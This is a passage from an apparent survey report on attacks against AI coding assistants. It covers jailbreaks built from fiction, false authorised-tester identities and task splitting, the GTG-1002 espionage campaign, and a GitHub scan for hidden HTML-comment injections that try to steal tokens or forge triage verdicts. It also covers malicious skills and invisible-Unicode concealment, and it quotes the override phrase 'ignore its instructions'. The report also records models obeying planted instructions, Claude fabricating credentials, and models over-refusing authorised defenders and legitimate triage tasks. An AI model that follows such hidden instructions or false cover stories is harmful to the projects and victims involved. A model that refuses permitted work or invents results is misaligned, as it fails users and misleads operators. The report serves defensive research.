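Resistance to these two attacks also doesn't carry over to others. GPT-5.4 withstood both, but it saved Pulipaka and colleagues' false memories in more than 97 percent of attempts, and the later GPT-5.5 did so in up to 99.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 false memories meant to influence its later actions, but in Claude Code it often followed Wang and colleagues' planted package rules.

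## Fiction and false identity from the person giving the task

The person typing the request can also be the attacker. Such an attacker tells the assistant a false story because the assistant would probably refuse a plain request for malware or help with a break-in.

This attacker doesn't have to hide anything or fit the request into another person's task. After a refusal, he can reword the request or try another model.

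### Fiction, roles, false identity and split tasks

Some attackers invent a *fictional world* where hacking is normal and present the malware as part of the story. Some give the model an *assigned role*, a character whose job includes the forbidden work. Attackers often combine the two. Others *claim to be authorised security testers*, which is plausible because companies routinely pay for simulated attacks, known as penetration tests, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

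*Task splitting* divides a harmful job into parts that look harmless on their own. It withholds information instead of adding false information as the other three forms do, so it is not a jailbreak narrative by itself. Attackers can still combine it with one.

It matters whether the story would justify the request if it were true. A password stealer written for a character in a novel works just as well outside the novel, so a model can refuse without deciding whether the novel exists. But permission from a system's owner does make an attack on it legitimate, and a model that refused every request that claims permission would turn away honest testers too.

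### Facts that the model cannot check

Suppose someone asks for a program that tries a thousand passwords on the staff login page of a library's website. This is ordinary work if the library wants to know whether the page locks out repeated guesses, but it is the start of a break-in if the library hasn't given permission. The program would be the same in both cases, so a person who claims to have permission is asserting the only fact that distinguishes the two.

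Conventional software verifies identity with evidence from outside the conversation. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) lists authenticated sessions, identity providers and cryptographic credentials, none of which a user can create by typing a sentence. A coding assistant can also look for evidence in the project files, but a malicious user controls those too. Even so, one model in the paper's tests refused concrete requests for hostnames, API keys and other secrets despite false identity claims.

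Human experts have the same difficulty. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, collected 150 questions from a public forum for security specialists. One person said he was testing his own website with a password-guessing tool and that the server had limited his attempts. He asked whether the tool could make its guesses appear to come from many addresses. Three security experts classed this as a high-risk request that a model should refuse, though he may well have been telling the truth.

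### The identity claimed by GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

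The operators used Claude Code, connected through MCP to mostly open-source security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

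The operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They presented the attacks as real and permitted, not as fiction, although Anthropic calls this "role-play".

The group's framework also split attacks into separate jobs for Claude sub-agents, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says this let the group use Claude for parts of an attack without showing it the wider malicious context.

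That explanation is incomplete. Anthropic also describes Claude keeping its context across multi-day sessions, sorting stolen data by intelligence value and documenting the whole attack. Splitting may have hidden the plan from a sub-agent with one small job, but an instance that documented the attack must have seen much more of it. The false identity probably mattered more for that instance, since a real penetration tester also scans, breaks in and writes a report. Even so, a tester would have little reason to rank a client's records by intelligence value.

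Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the number of refusals, so how much each method contributed is unknown. Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection despite the story. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work, which hampered the operation because the operators had to check its results.

### A fictional password stealer

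On 18 March 2025, the day Pillar published its rules-file attack, the security company Cato Networks announced a jailbreak based on fiction. *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025) describes how a Cato researcher used a detailed fictional world to get ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot (the general assistant, not GitHub Copilot) to produce malware that stole login credentials from the Chrome browser. SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI* reports that hacking was normal in this world and that the malware worked against Chrome 133 in a controlled test.

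Cato emphasises that the researcher had never written malware before. But he worked in threat intelligence, so he probably knew more than most beginners about what malware has to do and how to tell whether it works. Cato also gives no success rate for the demonstration. Still, the claim that inexperienced people can get usable malware has some independent support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware generated with AI.

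### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its hacking cases mostly describe the operators' tools and victims, with little about what the operators told Claude to get its help.

The clearest example of reframing in the report comes from an influence operation in the Central African Republic. An operator there used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on political criteria. When Claude flagged the political weighting, he gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. He was not asking for code, but a programmer could rename a suspicious function just as easily.

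Attackers also write standing instructions. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, saved its instructions, target lists and stolen credentials between sessions so that each new session could continue the campaign. Such instructions could include a false identity, though Anthropic doesn't say that GTG-10007's did.

*CyberCartel использовала Claude и Grok для атак на более чем 400 организаций*, an article on the-geek.ru, describes a criminal group that used Claude and Grok to attack more than 400 organisations in Latin America. The group reportedly presented its tasks as work in a test environment and switched models when one refused. Anthropic has since blocked the group's access to Claude. The article is several steps from the evidence, since it relies on Tom's Hardware, which cites research by the company Straiker that The Information published.

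### How often models refuse

Researchers have built many collections of malicious coding requests to measure refusals, but the results are hard to compare. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen of these collections, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. None included Fleiss' kappa or a similar statistic to show how much raters agreed on what counted as a refusal.

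The collections also mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations. In an unpublished test by the same researchers, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the harmful requests for explanations. They refused the matching requests for code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The same model will therefore look safer on a collection with a larger share of requests for explanations.

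*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) compares eleven ways of disguising malware requests. One of them is DeepInception, which places the request inside a story within a story. Another goes by the name "benign expression". The figures show how often each model refused:

| Model | Nested fiction | Benign expression | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 50% | 61% |
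| GPT-4o | 54% | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 34% | 61% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 69% | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen-Coder-Turbo | 51% | 41% | 59% |

Benign expression produced fewer refusals than nested fiction in all five models. An elaborate story may itself make a request look suspicious. However, these models date from 2024, and an answer that isn't a refusal may not contain working malware.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with an invented conversation history rather than a fictional world or a false identity. Before the real request, they inserted two replies in which the model had supposedly accepted or refused the same request. Anyone who writes the software that calls a model can do this, because that software supplies the history.

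They also tried splitting the task. The model received the original request, then questions that moved from explanation to feasibility to a limited demonstration, and finally a request for another version. The table gives the average over eight models. "Complied" means that the model provided everything important that the request called for.

| What came before the final request | Requests tested | Complied |
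|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 ambiguous | 75.3% |
| Two invented refusals | the same 50 | 57.8% |
| Two invented acceptances | the same 50 | 81.0% |
| Nothing | 75 of mixed risk | 74.2% |
| The task in steps | the same 75 | 57.2% |
| The task in steps, ending with a reported failure | the same 75 | 60.3% |

Invented refusals had a larger effect than invented acceptances. Invented acceptances gained less than six percentage points over a direct request, and the gain varied when the researchers repeated parts of the test. If real refusals work like the invented ones, an attacker whose request fails is better off starting a new conversation than arguing in the old one.

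Splitting the task made six of the eight models less helpful. The two Claude models and MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drops, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra complied more often. Answers mentioned the earlier conversation in 57 of the 105 cases where a model changed from complying to refusing, but in only 14 of the 298 cases where it still complied.

This doesn't contradict what Anthropic reports about GTG-1002. In the test, the original request stayed in the conversation, so the model could see where the steps were leading. GTG-1002 gave separate parts to separate sub-agents. The test therefore shows that splitting a request often backfires when the model can see the whole request, but it doesn't show what happens when each instance sees only one part.

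The authorised-tester claim met less resistance in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026). Four models, including a Claude Sonnet model and GPT-4o-mini, attacked the same vulnerable system in 400 runs, with instructions that described the work as authorised penetration testing. If a model refused at the start, the software repeated the authorisation once. After that, no model continued to refuse on grounds of content. All 400 runs used the claim, so they can't show how many refusals it prevented.

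Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports how more recent models handled malicious, dual-use and harmless tasks in a Claude Code harness. *Claude Code*, a third-party page of notes on the document, reproduces some of the results. Mythos Preview refused 96.72 percent of the malicious requests and completed 92.75 percent of the dual-use and harmless tasks. Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94 percent of the malicious requests and completed 97.47 percent of the other tasks.

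Mythos Preview let through about 3 percent of the malicious requests, compared with 19 percent for Sonnet, but failed on about 7 percent of the acceptable tasks, compared with Sonnet's 3 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only Sonnet's runs included an extra reminder connected with its file tool. The figures also don't separate requests with a cover story from those without. The later Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding safety tests, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its system card.

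### Honest users who say they have permission

Refusal training also makes models decline some legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All came from defenders authorized to do the work. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3.

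The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about securing a system and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of prompts without them. These figures count vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals.

Students who said they were authorised got more refusals. Models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned the defending team, the competition or permission, and 11.6 percent of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such statements mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate them with jailbreaks.

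People may also be more likely to mention permission when they ask for something risky, so the difference doesn't prove that the statement caused the refusals. The researchers removed the statements and asked again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. That is better evidence, but they describe rewording prompts that the models had already refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without the rewording. The group was also small, with only about 135 of the 2,390 prompts mentioning authorisation, judging by the published rates.

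*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found the same effect in another field. Four small open models refused harmless requests more often when prompts included a claim of authority that the models couldn't verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so it depends on more than the logic of the claim.

In the 400 penetration-testing runs, by contrast, no refusal lasted when the prompts claimed authorisation. This may be because those runs repeated the claim after a refusal, while Campbell and colleagues counted the answer to a single message. The penetration-testing runs also gave the model a whole professional assignment instead of adding a phrase to a question. A persistent attacker with a well-prepared story may therefore get further than an honest student who mentions permission in passing.

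Refusal training that works in conversation can also fail when a model operates software. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's finding that some misuse seen when the model operated software through a graphical interface was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Coding assistants mostly use text commands, so the gap may be smaller for them, but a refusal rate from a chat test is still a doubtful guide to how an assistant will behave when it runs programs.

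### Classifiers and account bans

Companies also run *classifiers*, separate programs that examine requests or answers and can block them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic now blocks individual requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development, on its most capable models. In Yang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's systems blocked some high-risk requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model gave no answer. A study that counts only the model's own refusals would miss these blocks.

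A classifier can recognise ransomware whatever story surrounds it. It has no advantage with a password-guessing program for the library, because the missing fact isn't in the code either. Classifiers also block harmless work. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) asked five models to sort 6,675 existing test prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. One model's provider rejected 123 of the prompts on policy grounds, although the researchers wanted only a label.

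Account monitoring covers a longer period, so it can reveal a pattern that splitting a task hides from the model. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80 percent had misused Claude Code, and 67 percent had used Claude to develop malware. Anthropic selected accounts with enough detail for analysis, so the percentages may not apply to all the accounts it banned.

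The type of request alone didn't identify the most dangerous users. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because its software chained the techniques into a largely autonomous operation. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect such chains.

Monitoring usually works only after an attack has begun. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations, and Anthropic needed ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Stolen API keys make monitoring harder because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. When a group moves between Claude and Grok, as CyberCartel reportedly did, neither Anthropic nor xAI sees all of its requests.

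### Verified access for security professionals

With verified access, the provider checks a user's identity outside the prompt instead of relying on a claim in it. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

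OpenAI's highest levels of access included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that OpenAI reasoned that the same tools serve attack and defence, so access should depend partly on who is using them. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program for higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do.

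An identity check can confirm who someone is, but not whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits verified users from creating malware, stealing data or testing systems without authorisation, so the company has to keep monitoring what they do.

Anthropic's 2026 cases show why a professional background isn't enough, since two of the people involved might have looked like plausible applicants. One, a member of GTG-10007, had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. The other, an extortionist, claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had robbed.

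Verified accounts may also become worth stealing. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Defenders have to enrol before they need help, because a student who applies halfway through an attack still has to work with the ordinary model and its refusals.

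## What has been found in public repositories

Most evidence on planted instructions comes from researchers attacking their own test projects, so it shows what can work but not how often strangers try it on real projects. Nakibly and Babo measured how often this happens on GitHub in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026).

Researchers searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments, plus two million READMEs, for text that GitHub does not display but an AI agent receives. Of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, 2,281 contained hidden text addressed to AI agents. Only 43 of those were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million.

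### How the search worked

The researchers collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. The other 47.6 million items, which included comments and older issues going back to August 2025, came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. GH Archive has become incomplete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2 percent of the issues in the researchers' own collection.

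The first search checked one month of activity for 3,721 suspicious phrases and, after some filtering, produced 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing and testing prompt injection. The next search therefore looked for concealment, whatever the wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant extracting HTML comments.

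| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Software kept those with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model looked for text aimed at AI agents | 34,448 |
| A stronger model checked the results | 13,141 |
| The researchers removed text copied from project templates | 5,251 |
| The researchers reviewed each remaining item by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60 percent of what the second model had kept. Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the template into each new item, so the submitter appears to have hidden the guidance.

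Manual review mattered even more for the count of attacks. The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items the model had labelled as harmless steering.

Manual review can't recover anything the models missed, though, and the study has no estimate of how much that was. The fast model in the first step was GPT-5.6 Luna, which was later the only one of five models to obey any of the attacks. The researchers had told it to treat the hidden text strictly as data, but an attack that fooled it at this stage would have been left out of the study.

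The search also excluded visible instructions. Semantic hijacking usually relies on readable text, so the study provides little evidence of how common it is. For all these reasons, the rate of one in 3.3 million is a minimum.

### What the hidden text was for

Two thirds of the hidden text came from projects coordinating their own agents. The README column counts repositories.

| Purpose | Issues, pull requests and comments | READMEs |
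|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attack | 43 | 4 |

In one project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden comment with its name and the time. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. The hidden comments let agents coordinate without cluttering the page for human readers.

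The steering was mostly harmless too. In 43 items, the text only asked an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. Some pull requests contained plans, written for an agent, that the author had deliberately hidden from human reviewers. Several projects used defensive text to tell agents not to edit the section where a person vouches for the testing. One project asked any automated agent to add three robot emojis to its pull request title, which would identify it as automated.

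Some of this material is only loosely "addressed to AI agents". Ordinary scripts, not language models, read 533 of the 1,519 coordination messages, for example to decide which agent should get an issue. Five projects account for 56 percent of this category.

However, coordination messages rose quickly, from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September. Of these messages, 47, in 10 projects, recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment on a project could forge one. Nakibly and Babo didn't check whether the software that reads the messages verifies who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real format.

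Hidden text aimed at an AI agent is weak evidence of an attack, which makes attacks hard for defenders to identify. In this collection, 98 percent of the cases were not hostile.

### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. They exclude instructions that owners plant to test their own agents, and outsiders' tests that are clearly labelled and can't do harm.

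Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets. They typically told the agent to print its environment variables, which often contain access tokens, or to send a token to an outside address. Another 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, and 8 tried to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these addressed triage agents, which label and sort new issues, five addressed agents in automated build and test jobs, and two addressed code review agents. The other 19 attacks addressed any agent that read the text.

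Triage agents are an obvious target because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and the agent reads it straight away. Thirty-nine of the 43 attacks were in issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which adopted AI triage early and publicly. In nine cases, the text included the names of the agent's real tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's workflow definitions, so the attacker must have read the definitions.

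A forged note in an issue on a Microsoft project shows how this preparation helps. The visible part of the issue was an ordinary report. The hidden part was written as an internal message to the triage agent, with a false claim that someone had already reviewed the issue and an instruction to output the exact values that would let the issue through. The note used false authority in the same way as the fake audit notice in *GitInject*, but it also included the correct field names.

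The other example involved a small game bot on Discord that turned users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which the owner had a coding agent implement. One request was for a new command. Its hidden part instructed the agent to make the command also give the requester a million points each time someone used it, and to keep this secret during review because it was a surprise.

This is the closest of the 43 to semantic hijacking, since the agent's job was to write whatever users asked for. The extra points were still an addition, because the command would have worked without them. But a reviewer who saw only the displayed request would have had no reason to look for the extra points.

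The total of 43 makes the attacks look more varied than they were. One account filed 11 nearly identical issues in its own repositories on one day in June. Each required any agent fixing the issue to first star the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project. These issues make up most of the 16 side jobs. Counting them as one attack would reduce the total to 33.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo included these attacks because such services can receive real secrets. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, most accounts were also well established, with a median age of 2.8 years. The study did not determine whether any of the attacks succeeded against the real agents.

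Few projects removed the attacks. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Seven of the eight deleted ones were issues from the June account, which had deleted its own repositories. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but an agent could still read them because closing an issue doesn't remove its text.

The four READMEs with attacks contained only two different texts, because two of the repositories were renamed copies of the other two. One text, added by the project's own lead developer, told language models to buy a particular kind of token. The other told coding agents to carry out a long download and training procedure without asking the user for confirmation.

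### Why the low count for invisible Unicode is limited

Nakibly and Babo conclude that invisible Unicode plays a negligible role in practice. They base this on a search of two million READMEs for HTML comments and invisible characters (tag characters, zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and variation selectors). The invisible characters appeared in 1,777 READMEs, or 0.09 percent.

The researchers decoded all of these by hand. Nearly all were legitimate, such as those in emoji and Persian text. Some were demonstrations in repositories about attacking AI systems. Others were copies of a well-known jailbreak that had spread, evidently without anyone meaning to copy it, from repository descriptions into automatically generated lists of popular projects.

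Only one README had an invisible message for an agent reading the file. The message, written in tag characters, told language models, "especially copilot", to praise a named contributor's commits, address the repository's author by an honorific title and keep the instructions confidential. The researchers classed it as steering rather than an attack. They also checked 250,000 READMEs from new repositories and found no attacks and no injections in invisible Unicode.

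This is good evidence about READMEs, but maintainers write those, and few maintainers want to attack their own users. Outsiders mostly attack through issues, where the detector looked only for HTML comments. It would have missed the tag characters that Embrace The Red put in a GitHub issue to manipulate Jules. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports another method the detector would have missed, in which testers hid instructions inside an empty link. GitHub displayed a harmless-looking issue, but the assistant read the raw text.

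Nakibly and Babo argue that they missed little by searching issues only for HTML comments, because such comments held the AI-directed text in 105 of the 107 READMEs. They are probably right that HTML comments are the usual choice, since an attacker can use one to hide ordinary text in an issue, and the model can read it without decoding.

That advantage largely disappears in a rules file. Developers often open rules files in an editor, which shows an HTML comment as plain text, and Claude Code removes block-level comments from CLAUDE.md when it loads the file. Attackers therefore have a better reason to use invisible characters there. The researchers did not scan rules files, where Karliner hid the message in the 2025 demonstration, so their finding doesn't show that the Rules File Backdoor is rare.

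### Replaying the attacks on five models

The researchers tested whether the 43 attacks might work by giving each one to five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had four tools, including a shell. The tools were mocks, so the researchers recorded what a model requested without carrying it out. They also ran every item with its HTML comments removed.

| Model | Attacks carried out | No answer | Pointed out the injection | No answer, comments removed |
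|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out seven attacks fully and one partly. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. This may be because applying a label is a normal part of triage, while sending environment variables to a stranger's server isn't. Seven of the eight successes were against triage agents. Projects tend to use small, cheap models for triage because the agent runs on every new issue.

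Opus never carried out an attack, but it gave no answer in 22 of 43 runs, which left the legitimate task undone. In six runs it still gave no answer after the researchers had removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible part. Someone who only wanted to keep an issue from being processed could exploit this. GPT-5.6 Terra also never carried out an attack, and it gave an answer every time.

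No model carried out an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost guaranteed, because all 43 attacks were in HTML comments and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the model didn't take it without the hidden text. The result confirms that the comments caused the harmful actions, but the test didn't cover attacks hidden in other ways.

Each model gave a single response to each attack, so the researchers could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step. A model that began by reading a harmless-looking file might have gone on to send its contents elsewhere. Zero successes in 43 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8 percent. The rate could be higher still, because that estimate assumes independent attacks and the 11 nearly identical issues were not independent. The short system prompts only approximated those of real projects,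 whose own software may add or remove protections.

### How the open web compares

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. They found about 15,400, including some from two search engines for internet-connected servers.

Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 findings per million GitHub items with about 13 per million pages on the web. The web figure is somewhat too high because it counts roughly 3,300 instructions from the two search engines but not the pages those engines cover. The main collection alone gives about 10 per million. The two rates also measure different things, since most of the GitHub findings come from projects managing their own agents.

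Much of the hidden text on the web comes from a conflict between site operators and bots. The most common message was a command for an AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Site operators had placed 78 percent of the instructions, often in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Some were requests that AI systems not reuse personal information, and others were attempts to make bots reveal themselves.

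Only 13 of the instructions were meant to extract secrets, compared with 19 of the 43 attacks on GitHub. A program that summarises web pages often has nothing worth stealing, while an agent in a GitHub workflow may have a token that lets it change the project's code.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of the instructions tried to replace the model's current task, and 43 percent used jailbreak-style language. The first figure is unsurprising because they found candidates by searching for 3,963 phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. The search would have missed text that steered a model without such a phrase, so it can't show, for example, how common plausible recommendations of bad packages are.

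They also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models that were asked to summarise the pages. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1 percent when they received its HTML. Converting the page to plain text removes the clues in the HTML that some text is hidden. The rate fell to 0.2 percent when the models received the full server response, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the input was too long.

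In six runs, a model recognised the instruction as an injection and followed it anyway. Howard's algebra test had a similar outcome.

### Malicious skills

Attacks are much easier to find in public collections of skills. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984 from the ClawHub marketplace, about one in 52. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 from two other registries, about one in 630. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 from seven registries, about one in 375.

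The rates differ partly because the researchers used different collections and different standards of proof. A few prolific attackers also have a large effect on the rates. In the study of 98,380 skills, one attacker was responsible for 54 percent of the malicious skills. On ClawHub, one account produced more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern.

Even the lowest of these rates is thousands of times the rate of attacks in GitHub issues. Skills attract attackers because they can include programs as well as instructions, and because users install them voluntarily. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were conventional malware presented as skills.

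False stories are common in malicious skills in public repositories, although they are often meant for people rather than the AI. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 of 131 confirmed malicious skills combined a harmless description with a hidden purpose. The largest group, 34 skills, installed malware. One presented itself as a coding agent and told the user to download a "driver package", which sounds like a normal requirement.

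Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk found prompt injection in 91 percent of the 76 malicious skills they examined. They suggest that the injection prepares the assistant to accept code that a person would reject. Their prompt injection category covers text hidden in Unicode, fake system messages and orders to ignore instructions, so the figure doesn't show how often attackers used each technique.

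There is little direct evidence of hidden instructions in skills. The study of 98,380 skills found instructions hidden in HTML comments or invisible Unicode among the 157 malicious skills, but it treats the two hiding places as one category. An earlier scan, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), flagged a weakness in 26.1 percent of 31,132 skills but hidden instructions in only 31. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes six publicly documented injection attacks, but its example of hidden Unicode in a skill is a researcher's demonstration, the altered OpenAI skill that Embrace The Red described.

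Two skills from one ClawHub account come closest to combining a jailbreak narrative with Unicode tricks outside a laboratory. According to *MalSkillBench*, the skills told the assistant that it was an autonomous, sovereign agent, and a helper script rewrote the assistant's own prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that the skills also inserted "unicode contraband" into everything the assistant wrote and tried to override its safety rules with a role-play jailbreak, but they saw no directly malicious action. The Unicode was in the assistant's messages, so this differs from hiding an instruction from a reviewer.

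The scans are poorly suited to finding semantic hijacking. In the study of 98,380 skills, a suspicious skill reached manual review only if it did something like send decoy passwords to an outside server or make an undocumented network connection. A skill that recommended an outdated way of storing passwords would have done neither.

### The missing count for rules files

No published scan seems to have counted planted instructions in rules files. This is a serious gap, because Galster and colleagues studied 2,853 GitHub repositories and found that these files are the dominant way to configure coding assistants and often the only one a project uses. Their study measured how projects use the files and did not check for tampering.

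Zhu and colleagues collected 480 rules files from 85 mostly popular repositories to use in their study of attacks on coding assistants. A sample that small, and weighted toward popular repositories, would be a poor place to look for something rare.

The closest thing to a scan is *We Scanned 34,266 Repos*, a post by Codacy, which sells code-checking software. It reports "gaps" in the assistant configuration files of one in four organisations. Its advice covers exposed passwords, access controls and unclear configurations, so the figure is better evidence of carelessness than of attacks.

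Counting invisible characters in rules files would be fairly easy, since a program can find them and a person can decode the results, as Nakibly and Babo did with READMEs. Readable attacks would be much harder to count. Some detectors in the PackHallu study wrongly flagged so many ordinary rules files that false alarms would probably far outnumber any real attacks in a search of thousands.

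## Showing or removing hidden characters

A program that counts invisible characters can just as easily flag or delete them. This could happen at five points before a rules file reaches a model. The hosting site, the developer's editor and an automated scan before maintainers merge a change would warn a person. The harness and the tokenizer would change the text the model receives, usually without anyone noticing.

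### Warnings on the hosting site and in the editor

The warning GitHub introduced on 1 May 2025 appears only when someone views a file on github.com, so a developer who downloads the project with Git doesn't see it. The announcement mentions only files, but outsiders mostly attack agents through issues.

GitHub recommends Visual Studio Code for inspecting flagged files. The editor first added its protection in response to Trojan Source, an attack that makes code display in a different order from the one a compiler reads. According to *What's new and improved in Visual Studio Code 1.62* (2021), the editor began to show directional formatting characters by default. It now highlights other hidden characters too, but in its February 2022 release, it stopped highlighting invisible and look-alike characters when the characters around them suggest a non-ASCII script (Visual Studio Code, 2022). This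 spares people who write in Persian or Hindi from seeing boxes throughout their text, but it may also let an attacker avoid the highlighting by surrounding a hidden message with visible words in such a script.

False alarms remain a problem for some users. In *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, Halonen (2024) advised users of the proof language Lean to turn off the highlighting of look-alike characters because it put orange boxes around common mathematical symbols. Invisible characters have a separate setting, but an irritated developer may well turn off both.

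An editor can also only highlight characters that it recognises as suspicious. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) reports that the GlassWorm malware used characters from the Private Use Area, a range that Unicode reserves for custom symbols. These characters usually display as blanks if no font defines them, and the ones GlassWorm used didn't show up in code editors.

Developers also approve text that never appears in an editor. When a developer connects an outside tool through MCP, the assistant typically shows the tool's description once for approval and then sends it to the model on every turn. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tried eight ways of planting instructions through such a tool. All eight reached the model's context, and four got past a filter that searched for suspicious strings.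 Only the version in tag characters both got past the filter and was invisible in the approval view. The experiment did not test whether a model would obey the instructions. Rashidi proposes that approval views faithfully show the characters the model will receive.

### Scanning proposed changes

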